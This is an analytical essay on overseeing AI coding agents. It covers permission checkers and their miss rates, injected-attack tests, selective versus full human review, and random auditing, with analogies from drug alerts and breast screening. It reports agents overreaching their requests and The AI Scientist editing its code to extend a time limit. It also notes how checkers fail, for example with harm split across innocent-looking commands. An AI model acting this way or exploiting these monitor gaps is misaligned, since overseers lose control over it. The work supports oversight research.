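Anthropic published newer figures for auto mode in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% can't be compared with the 17% for overreaching actions. Anthropic also commissioned a test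 of 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, which could change that result.

Both checkers did far worse when the user's request was vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as which files to delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that file edits inside the project skip the checker, and these made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, the agent often edited the underlying files instead. Even among the actions it examined, the checker missed 70.3% of those that went too far and stopped 31.9% of the permitted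 ones.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, another coding agent. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was out of scope. The tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so these results are weak evidence of how often checkers fail in ordinary work.

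### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also select actions for review itself, by stopping to ask when it is unsure. This can catch problems that no rule or checker would, such as a request with two reasonable meanings. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* liked being asked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once.

The method fails when the agent guesses at missing information instead of asking. In that study, 12 people used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. An agent that was hiding something would have even less reason to ask, so the agent's own requests shouldn't be the only way to choose which actions a person sees.

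Too many questions are an obvious nuisance, but a missing question is hard to notice because the result looks the same as one the agent was right to be sure of. A team can test for missing questions by giving the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks and counting how often it asks. The count may depend on the agent's mode, since auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation.

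The wording of a request can help predict whether an agent will propose an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues found that when users named the exact target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed one, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. For the vaguest requests, the figures were 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. When the researchers added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

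A minute spent setting limits before the agent starts may therefore be more useful than a minute spent on any later prompt. But the experiment didn't test whether users would supply such limits if asked. The researchers took the limits it used from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct.

### Commands, plans or finished work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes gaps between what a user asks for, what an agent plans and what it does. The mistakes a person can spot depend on whether they step in before handing over the task, when the agent presents its plan, while it works or after it finishes.

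Catching a bad approach takes the least effort at the planning stage, and people do seem to pay attention to plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and anyone who approved by reflex would reject hardly any. The rate doesn't show whether they reject the right plans, because rejecting 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure. The button for rejecting a plan also invites the user to say what to change, so some rejections are probably ordinary requests for revisions. To find out whether users catch bad plans, researchers would need to plant flaws in some of them.

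Approving a plan is also a bigger decision than approving a command. In Claude Code, approving a plan normally starts auto mode, so one click can replace dozens of later prompts. The agent may then depart from the plan. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who had approved a plan to run those experiments would have had no warning of this.

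Reviewing single commands can catch such departures, but it misses harm that is spread over several steps. Suppose an agent exports some customer records to test a report, saves all the project's files to version control, and an hour later pushes them to a public repository. Testing with real records is common, saving files is routine, and nothing in the push command shows that customer records are included. A reviewer could approve all three steps without realizing that together they publish the data. *Shall We Approve?* lists attacks that split harm across innocent-looking commands among those it did not test.

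Anthropic's checker partly protects against this. It treats commands joined in one line as a single action, and it evaluates scripts the agent has written before they run. When one agent hands work to another, the checker reviews the assignment first and the second agent's full list of actions later, when it can only add a warning.

Someone reviewing the finished work can see the combined result, but that is too late if the data is already public. It therefore works best to combine these reviews, with a person approving the plan and any irreversible step, then checking everything else at the end.

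### What to show the reviewer

People reviewing an agent's finished work need some account of what it did, but a longer account isn't necessarily better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots, and found it long and repetitive. On a task about an aquarium, 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. One participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two.

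The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification took longest to use, and the study used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference. But people's explanations suggest that the design mattered too. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Someone who sees in a flowchart that the agent visited the right website can easily overlook that it misread the page.

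For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the normal display and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and two in each set were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

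The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of that confidence. They reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The list of assumptions seems more useful, because it shows reviewers where the agent made a choice they might disagree with. Approval prompts could also let people propose an alternative, which several people in the first study wanted to do instead of only accepting or refusing.

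### When the agent and the checker miss the same thing

The main danger of selective review is that nobody sees the harmful actions the checker fails to flag. A checker's average miss rate can understate this danger, because an agent doesn't propose harmful actions at random. Most of its mistakes are actions that its own model treated as acceptable, and a checker built on a similar model, with similar information, may well treat them as acceptable too. For example, with invented numbers, a checker that misses 5% of harmful commands in general might miss half of those this agent proposes.

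Using a different or better model to check actions did little to help in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker and missed 80% of the out-of-scope actions, while Codex used two different models and missed 93%. When a stronger model checked the same actions, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block. The stronger model also led Claude Code to block far more permitted actions.

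The agents and checkers mostly lacked the same information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that only the user's own files were meant, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. When the researchers stated the limits, the same checkers did much better on the same actions:

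| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Permitted actions stopped: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Some of the remaining misses come from information the designers chose to withhold from the checker. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of commands, which could carry hidden instructions. Anthropic accepts that the checker then can't determine where a job number came from. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues tested a range of models with the same checking procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without command results and 4% with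 them.

This suggests escalating an action when the decision depends on something only the user may know, such as who owns the files or what the team agreed last week. If a checker can't tell what a script does, a trial run in a sandbox will usually be more informative than a person's glance at the command. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often users would notice the problem in time.

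A checker can detect that an action lacks permission and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating in one run, but still approved 16 of them, usually because it rated the effect as small or reversible. A fixed rule could send every action with a low authorisation rating to the user. With the original requests, that rule would have sent the user few of the out-of-scope actions, because the checker rated 74 of the 84 as authorised.

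## Experiments that compare full and selective review

To find out whether selection makes reviewers better or only saves them work, researchers have to compare people who review everything with people who review a selection. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers showed every tester every prompt and compared them with a checker, so it didn't make this comparison. Studies of people supervising an AI assistant, doctors receiving warnings about drug interactions, and radiologists screening for breast cancer come closer.

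### Eighteen actions, seven of them unwanted

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the US, none of whom worked in software, to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the requests. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and announcing the trip publicly.

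Some participants approved or denied all 18 actions. For others, a language model had compared each action with the user's request beforehand and let 8 run, leaving 10 for the participant to approve or deny. The rest wrote their own rules before the day began.

| Who saw what | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
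| Actions picked by a model | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Actions covered by the user's own "ask" rules | 35 | 10.9 | about 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The model's selection had perfect coverage, since the 10 actions it escalated included all seven that overreached. Every failure in the selective-review group was therefore an overreaching action that a person approved. The selection also raised the base rate of overreach from 39% (7 of 18) to 70% (7 of 10), but participants still blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw everything. The 5.7-point gap could easily be chance, since its margin of error is at least 8 points, but there is no sign of an improvement. By the break-even test, the selector would have needed coverage above 100% to match full review.

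The model's selection saved people some work and prevented some mistakes on harmless actions. The assistant completed 96.9% of the necessary actions with the selection, compared with 94.1% when people decided on everything. Participants also spent longer on each prompt with the selection, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Some of that increase must be because the model had removed the easy prompts, so it doesn't show that people studied the overreach more closely.

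Participants under selective review don't seem to have adjusted at all to the higher base rate of overreach, which in theory should have helped them. The people who saw everything had a d′ of about 1.8, and a reviewer with that ability who adjusted fully to the new base rate would have blocked about 83% of the overreach. This estimate is probably too high, because the three necessary actions the model escalated, a paid booking and two deletions, looked more like overreach than the necessary actions it let run. Participants under selective review knew only that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and they got no feedback on their approvals during the day, so they may not have realised that they should now refuse most of the prompts.

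The experiment was also a mild test of full review. Reviewers spent less than two and a half minutes deciding on 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic found its lowest catch rate after 50 or more. Overreach was also common even before the model selected which prompts to show. Because reviewers had little time to tire and overreach was not rare, the selection had few chances to improve their judgement. The result may not hold for a developer on their two-hundredth prompt of the day.

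Some approvals weren't mistakes. Among the people who saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan counted the call as overreach because the task hadn't asked for it. Excluding the call, people blocked 68% of the overreach when they saw every action and 60% when the model chose which actions they saw, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. However, no real money or private data was at stake, and people might refuse more actions if it were.

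### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Participants who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until an agent made a request. This forgoes the expected benefit of writing rules in advance, that people can decide calmly before they see a plausible request.

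These participants faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. Their "ask" rules sent them the other 199, and they approved 133. If they had refused prompts as often as the people who reviewed every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreaching actions, roughly the same as full review. The weak result therefore came mainly from how often they approved actions when asked.

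It's unclear why they approved so much. The people who disliked an action most may have ruled it out with "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for spending money, and they still approved the lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% under full review. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

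Only 16 of the 35 people in this group were assigned at random, because Yan recruited the other 19 late in the study and gave them all the rule-writing version. Among people assigned at random, the gap with full review was 25 percentage points instead of 20, so the late recruits don't explain it. The gap with the model's selection was less certain and wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone in the full review and model selection groups joined during the random phase, so the late recruitment doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

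A few firm rules would have helped. Both attempts to access private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants' stated wishes also didn't reliably predict their later decisions. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, then received a prompt about it under an "ask" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, even though one blocked much less.

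### Drug alerts ranked by severity

When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another the patient is taking, hospital software shows an alert. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect such interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to how severe the interaction was. The comparison covered 71,350 alerts over a year, starting in February 2004.

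| Alerts doctors complied with | Tiered by severity | Not tiered |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used hard stops for the most severe interactions, so the software refused the order and the doctor could not override it. The 100% therefore isn't evidence of better attention. Like a deny rule in Claude Code, a hard stop works whether or not the doctor is paying attention, provided the list of forbidden combinations is right.

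The moderately severe alerts are better evidence about judgement, because doctors could still override them. A slide reporting the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the higher compliance to less alert fatigue, since the tiered hospital interrupted doctors less often. This is plausible, but the hospitals had different doctors and patients, and the tiers also changed how the alerts looked, which may have made the important ones easier to recognise.

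A later study avoided comparing different hospitals. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts on Overall Medication* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. These are the results for orders that triggered a single alert:

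| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have become more attentive. If they had accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones all along, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The study couldn't separate the two kinds before the change, so it can't rule this out. Doctors also accepted less than half as many interaction alerts as before, and nobody knows how many of the lost acceptances had protected a patient.

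The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital didn't change the rules for showing them. If fewer interruptions had freed up doctors' attention, they should have accepted a larger share of these alerts. They accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. The comparison is imperfect because some orders that used to trigger several alerts now triggered only one and so entered the table. Alerts also remained frequent, appearing on about 16% of orders, down from 25.6%, and the reduction may have been too small to change doctors' habits.

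Doctors can override most alerts even when the system is very selective. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions over two years at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, fewer than one for every hundred prescriptions. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them.

Compliance is also a poor measure of safety, because overriding an alert is often the right decision. A doctor may know that the patient has safely taken the two drugs that triggered the alert together for years, or may already have arranged a blood test to watch for problems. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies of drug interaction alerts, according to the review *Appropriateness of Overridden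 Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one alert in eleven justified an action that the doctor hadn't already taken. If that share applied elsewhere, a perfectly attentive doctor would change the prescription after fewer than 10% of alerts. The 29% compliance at the tiered hospital could then include many needless changes. Neither Paterno and colleagues nor the Baltimore study measured whether fewer patients were harmed, so these comparisons show that alert design affects what doctors do, but not that selection made patients safer.

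### One radiologist or two

Breast screening allows a better comparison because researchers can confirm cancers by biopsy and follow women to find cancers that screening missed. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans needed a second reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and for scans scored 8 or higher the AI also marked suspicious areas. They were supposed to read each scan without the marks first and then turn them on. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

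Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the results for the whole trial:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
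| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The uncertainty range for the increase in cancers found is 9% to 51%, so some improvement is very likely.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a woman has been told her scan is clear and before her next screening. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, estimate that the true difference plausibly lies between 35% fewer and 18% more with AI. The limit set before the trial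 was 20% more, so the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers with AI, compared with 73.8% without it. But radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, while only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Most of the remaining 65 must be cancers that would have appeared later, cancers that would never have caused harm, or chance differences between the groups. The details are fairly encouraging, since the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancers did not increase. Following the women through later screenings should help separate early detection from overdiagnosis.

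### What the AI scores contributed

MASAI is good evidence for reviewing some scans less, but not for leaving any unreviewed, because at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. The AI only selected which scans got a second reading.

The scores were well suited to that job. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, broke down the results for the first 80,000 women:

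| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

Scans with the top score made up 7% of all scans and contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. A second reader can add little for scans scored 1 to 9, because only one in a thousand of them contained a detectable cancer. If radiologists had read only the 2,875 top-scoring scans and performed equally well, they would have found 208 cancers, about as many as the 203 that double reading found in the other group. But they would have missed the 36 cancers in the remaining scans, and the trial didn't test this approach.

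These figures somewhat overstate the AI's coverage, because they count only cancers that someone found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. The cancers radiologists miss are therefore also harder for the AI to detect.

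The extra cancers found can't be attributed to selection alone. The marks may have helped radiologists notice tumours they would otherwise have overlooked, and radiologists could see from the scores when to be more suspicious. The researchers wanted both effects, and hoped that knowing the score would reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two readers had AI support and the number of readings didn't fall. Detection from ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase similar to MASAI's for women of the same age. The estimate is less reliable because the study took its comparison group from earlier records instead of assigning women at random. But it suggests that information from AI can improve detection without reducing human review. *AI software as a third reader in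 breast cancer screening* describes another study in which adding AI as an independent third reader did better than ordinary double reading.

The MASAI trial counted readings but not minutes per scan, so there is no direct evidence that radiologists used the time they saved to examine scans more carefully. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is now running the AI on scans from the standard group. Comparing scans with similar scores should show whether the AI reduced misses on high-risk scans and false alarms on low-risk ones, but it won't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its scores.

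The trial also had a safeguard that an organisation moving away from full review could copy. Before it began, the researchers decided they could stop it if detection with AI fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They checked after 80,000 women and found 6.1 per 1,000. A software team could set a minimum catch rate for planted errors before it reduces the number of prompts, and restore full review if the rate falls below that minimum.

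### When selection helped

The settings differ in ways that could explain why selection seemed to help in one and not in another:

| | Assistant's errands | Drug alerts | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load with full review | 18 prompts | In Baltimore, alerts on a quarter of orders | Two readings of every scan |
| Base rate before and after selection | 39%, then 70% | Perhaps 1 in 11 at first; unknown afterwards | 1 in 164, then 1 in 14 |
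| Quality of the selector | Escalated all seven overreaching actions | Ranked drug pairs with little regard to the patient | Put 85% of detected cancers in 7% of scans |
| Whether errors became visible | Not during the task | Hard to trace to an alert | Through biopsies and later cancers |
| Result of selection | Less work, no better detection | Sometimes more compliance, unknown benefit | Less work and more cancers found, with help from marks and scores |

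Detection improved where harm was rare in the full stream and the selector made it nearly twelve times as common in its selection. For the assistant's errands, the selector made harm less than twice as common. The AI in MASAI also gave radiologists information they could act on, such as the location of a suspicious spot, whereas people who saw the model's selection got the same description of each action as people who saw everything. A team that uses an automated checker to choose prompts should therefore show reviewers why it chose each one, although the experiments don't establish how much this would help with agents.

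Feedback may also matter. The lead in cancers detected grew from 20% after the first 80,000 women to 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, partly by seeing the test results of women they had recalled. The change could also be due to chance. A person who approves an unnecessary purchase or a risky drug combination often gets no comparable feedback.

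This pattern is only a hypothesis. There are too few comparisons, and too many differences between an errand and a mammogram, to tell which condition matters most. The evidence is stronger for directing *extra* attention to risky items than for hiding the rest, because the one arrangement that improved detection still had a person review every case.

An experiment with coding agents could test whether selective review helps because of the checker's information or because it gives reviewers less to check. Using a set of several hundred prompts with a few planted errors, researchers would randomly assign developers to review every prompt, every prompt with the checker's warnings attached, or only the prompts the checker selected. If warnings helped as much as selection, the benefit would come from the checker's information. If selection helped more with the same information, the lighter load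 would explain part of the benefit.

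## Sampling the actions nobody reviewed

Any team that reviews selectively needs to know how much harm its selector misses, which a random audit can estimate. An auditor picks actions at random from everything the agent did, including actions no person saw, and examines each one for as long as it takes to reach a firm verdict. Because every action has the same chance of selection, the share of harmful actions in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all the agent's actions, as long as the auditor recognises harm when it is there. Any one estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many samples.

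A team can estimate how many of an agent's actions are harmful by carefully auditing a random sample, but not by hurrying through all of them. Suppose the team has 100 hours to review 10,000 actions. If reviewers look at every action for 36 seconds and stop 3 harmful ones, they can't tell whether the agent proposed 3 harmful actions or 30. The same 100 hours would allow 300 audits of 20 minutes each. If 6 of those audits find harm, then about 2% of all the actions, or roughly 200, were probably harmful.

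An audit is a poor way to stop harm, though. If 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, a sample of 300 contains 0.3 of them on average. Reviewers who checked all 10,000 would stop more than one on average, even if they were as weak as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%. Auditing therefore has to be combined with another protection, such as a checker or a sandbox, and it shows how well that protection works.

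### What a clean sample shows

Audits of a good agent will often find nothing, which doesn't mean the harm rate is zero. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly drawn actions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest harm rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably plausible:

**upper 95% limit on the harm rate ≈ 3/n**

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For audits that take 20 minutes each, it gives:

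| Clean audits | Claim they support | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Harm rate below 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours |

A single harmful action in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 audits with one bad result support only "below 1.6%".

The rule assumes independent draws. If an auditor takes 300 actions from ten sessions, one misunderstood request can affect thirty of them, so the sample contains much less information than 300 independent draws would. Drawing whole sessions at random is often better because it lets the auditor notice harm spread over several steps, but *n* is then the number of sessions.

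The limit is also easy to misuse. Suppose an old agent has passed 3,000 audits without a fault and a new one has passed 300. Their limits are 0.1% and 1%, so a manager who treats those as estimates will think the new agent is ten times as dangerous, when the only difference is the number of audits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends using what is already known about the risk and considering the whole range of plausible rates. For the new agent, results from similar agents would be a sensible place to start.

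### The errors that full review leaves in place

*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, distinguishes two ways an audit can mislead: sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than applying the same test to every item would. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as choosing the wrong test or missing an error in a document the auditor has read.

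Examining every item removes only the sampling risk. According to the standard, an auditor can check all the transactions "and still fail to detect a material misstatement". (A revised version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.) Anthropic's testers saw every planted command, so sampling caused none of their misses.

Random audits also have nonsampling risk. If an auditor recognises only a share *c* of the harmful actions they examine, the upper limit after a clean sample of *n* actions rises to 3/(*n* × *c*). If *c* is 50%, 300 clean audits support the claim that less than 2% of actions are harmful, instead of less than 1%. A team can measure *c* by planting known faults in the audit sample. It can also have two auditors record their verdicts separately before comparing them, since an agreement reached in discussion may just be the senior person's opinion.

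The accounting standard says that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, and an appendix to PCAOB's earlier standard assumed that it was. Given how much reviewers of code and commands miss, a software team shouldn't assume the same without testing its auditors, whether human or AI. An AI auditor could check 30,000 actions cheaply, but if it missed the same problems as the checker, even a sample that large would look clean.

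Some harm is missing from the records being sampled. The standard's example is a company that leaves purchases out of its accounts. Sampling the recorded purchases won't reveal the missing ones, so the auditor starts from later payments instead. An agent's log has the same weakness if a script does something the harness doesn't record. To find these actions, an auditor could sample a database's record of deletions or a firewall's record of outgoing connections, and look for the authorised action behind each one.

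If 5 of 300 sampled actions have no usable log, the auditor can't drop them and report a clean sample of 295. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would still hold if all the unexamined items were bad. Here it wouldn't, because 5 harmful actions in 300 would already be a rate of 1.7%.

### Common faults and rare ones

Random audits work well for common faults. If an agent goes beyond the user's request in 5% of its actions, 300 audits will find about 15 cases and estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show whether a fix has cut the rate to 1%.

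Sampling works poorly for rare faults. If 1 action in 10,000 leaks a secret, 300 audits have a 3% chance of including a leak, so a clean result is almost as likely as it would be if the agent never leaked anything. Even if a fault occurs once in 5,000 actions, a team would have to audit 80,000 actions to find about 16 cases, and the standard error would still be about 25% of the estimated rate.

Planted errors don't have this problem, because the tester decides how many there are, but they give no information about how often real leaks occur. A team can get a rough idea of that by combining the measured catch rate with the real harm that its reviewers stopped:

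**harm that got through ≈ harm stopped × (1 − catch rate)/catch rate**

If reviewers stopped 3 real leaks in a month and catch 20% of planted ones, about 12 more real leaks probably got through. This estimate is very rough because, with only 3 caught, chance alone makes anything from about 2 to 35 missed leaks plausible. The real figure will be higher if real leaks are harder to spot than planted ones.

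### Sampling risky actions more heavily

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on routine actions like running tests. The PCAOB lets auditors divide items into similar groups and sample each group separately, and tells them to examine individually any item too important to leave to random selection. Every other item must have some chance of being selected. An audit that samples only the actions the checker flagged can't estimate the harm among unflagged actions.

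Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a month, and the checker rated 2,000 of them risky but allowed them. The auditor examines 250 from each group, then scales each group's result up to the group's full size:

| Group | Actions | Audited | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2,000 | 250 | 10 | 80 |
| Routine | 98,000 | 250 | 1 | 392 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 11 | 472 |

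The estimated harm rate is 0.47%. Someone who forgot the weights and divided 11 by 500 would get 2.2%, nearly five times as high.

Most of the estimated total here comes from a single harmful routine action, so the estimate is uncertain. With 1 harmful action found in 250, the true number in the routine group could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 2,200. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, a team should divide its audits between the groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the group's harm rate. With the rates in the table, that means about 30 audits of risky actions and 470 of routine ones. A team that mainly wants examples of harm to learn from should instead audit mostly risky actions, because they are ten times as likely to be harmful.

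### What factories found out about inspecting everything

Manufacturers debated whether to inspect everything decades before software companies did. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* traces the practice of judging a whole batch by a sample to Harold Dodge at Bell Labs in the 1930s. The US military popularized it during the Second World War, when it had to test bullets but couldn't fire them all.

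Under the plans that Dodge developed with Harry Romig, an inspector tests a random sample from each batch. The batch passes if the sample has few enough defects; otherwise, inspectors check the rest of the batch and replace any defective items. This limits the average share of defective items that leave the process, however bad the incoming batches are. Suppose the inspector tests 100 items from a large batch and passes it only if all are good. When 1% of items are defective, 37% of batches pass, so about 0.37% of outgoing items are defective. When 5% are defective, hardly any batches pass without a full check, so the outgoing share falls to 0.03%. The outgoing share never averages more than about 0.37%.

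That ceiling depends on inspectors finding every defect in the batches they check completely. If 5% of items are defective and inspectors find only 80% of those, about 1% of all items still get out defective, almost three times the supposed maximum. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* similarly treats 100% inspection as the ideal way to tell good batches from bad ones, which is true if inspectors make no mistakes.

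The share of defects that full inspection finds is less settled than people in the field tend to suggest. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* credits Joseph Juran, who edited a standard handbook on quality control, with an estimate of about 87%. A forum thread, *100% Inspection*, gives 80% and attributes it to Juran with a question mark. Neither figure should be applied to reviewers of AI agents, whose catch rate depends on what they see and how rare harm is. Even some visual inspection of nuclear weapons parts had never been tested for reliability before an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, described in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*.

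The formula credited to Juran is more useful than the percentage. It divides the number of true defects an inspector found by that number plus the number a second inspection shows the inspector missed. If the inspector found 80 and the second inspection finds 20 more, the inspector's accuracy is 80%. A careless audit makes reviewers look more accurate than they are. If the second inspection found only half of the missed defects, the inspector's true accuracy is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

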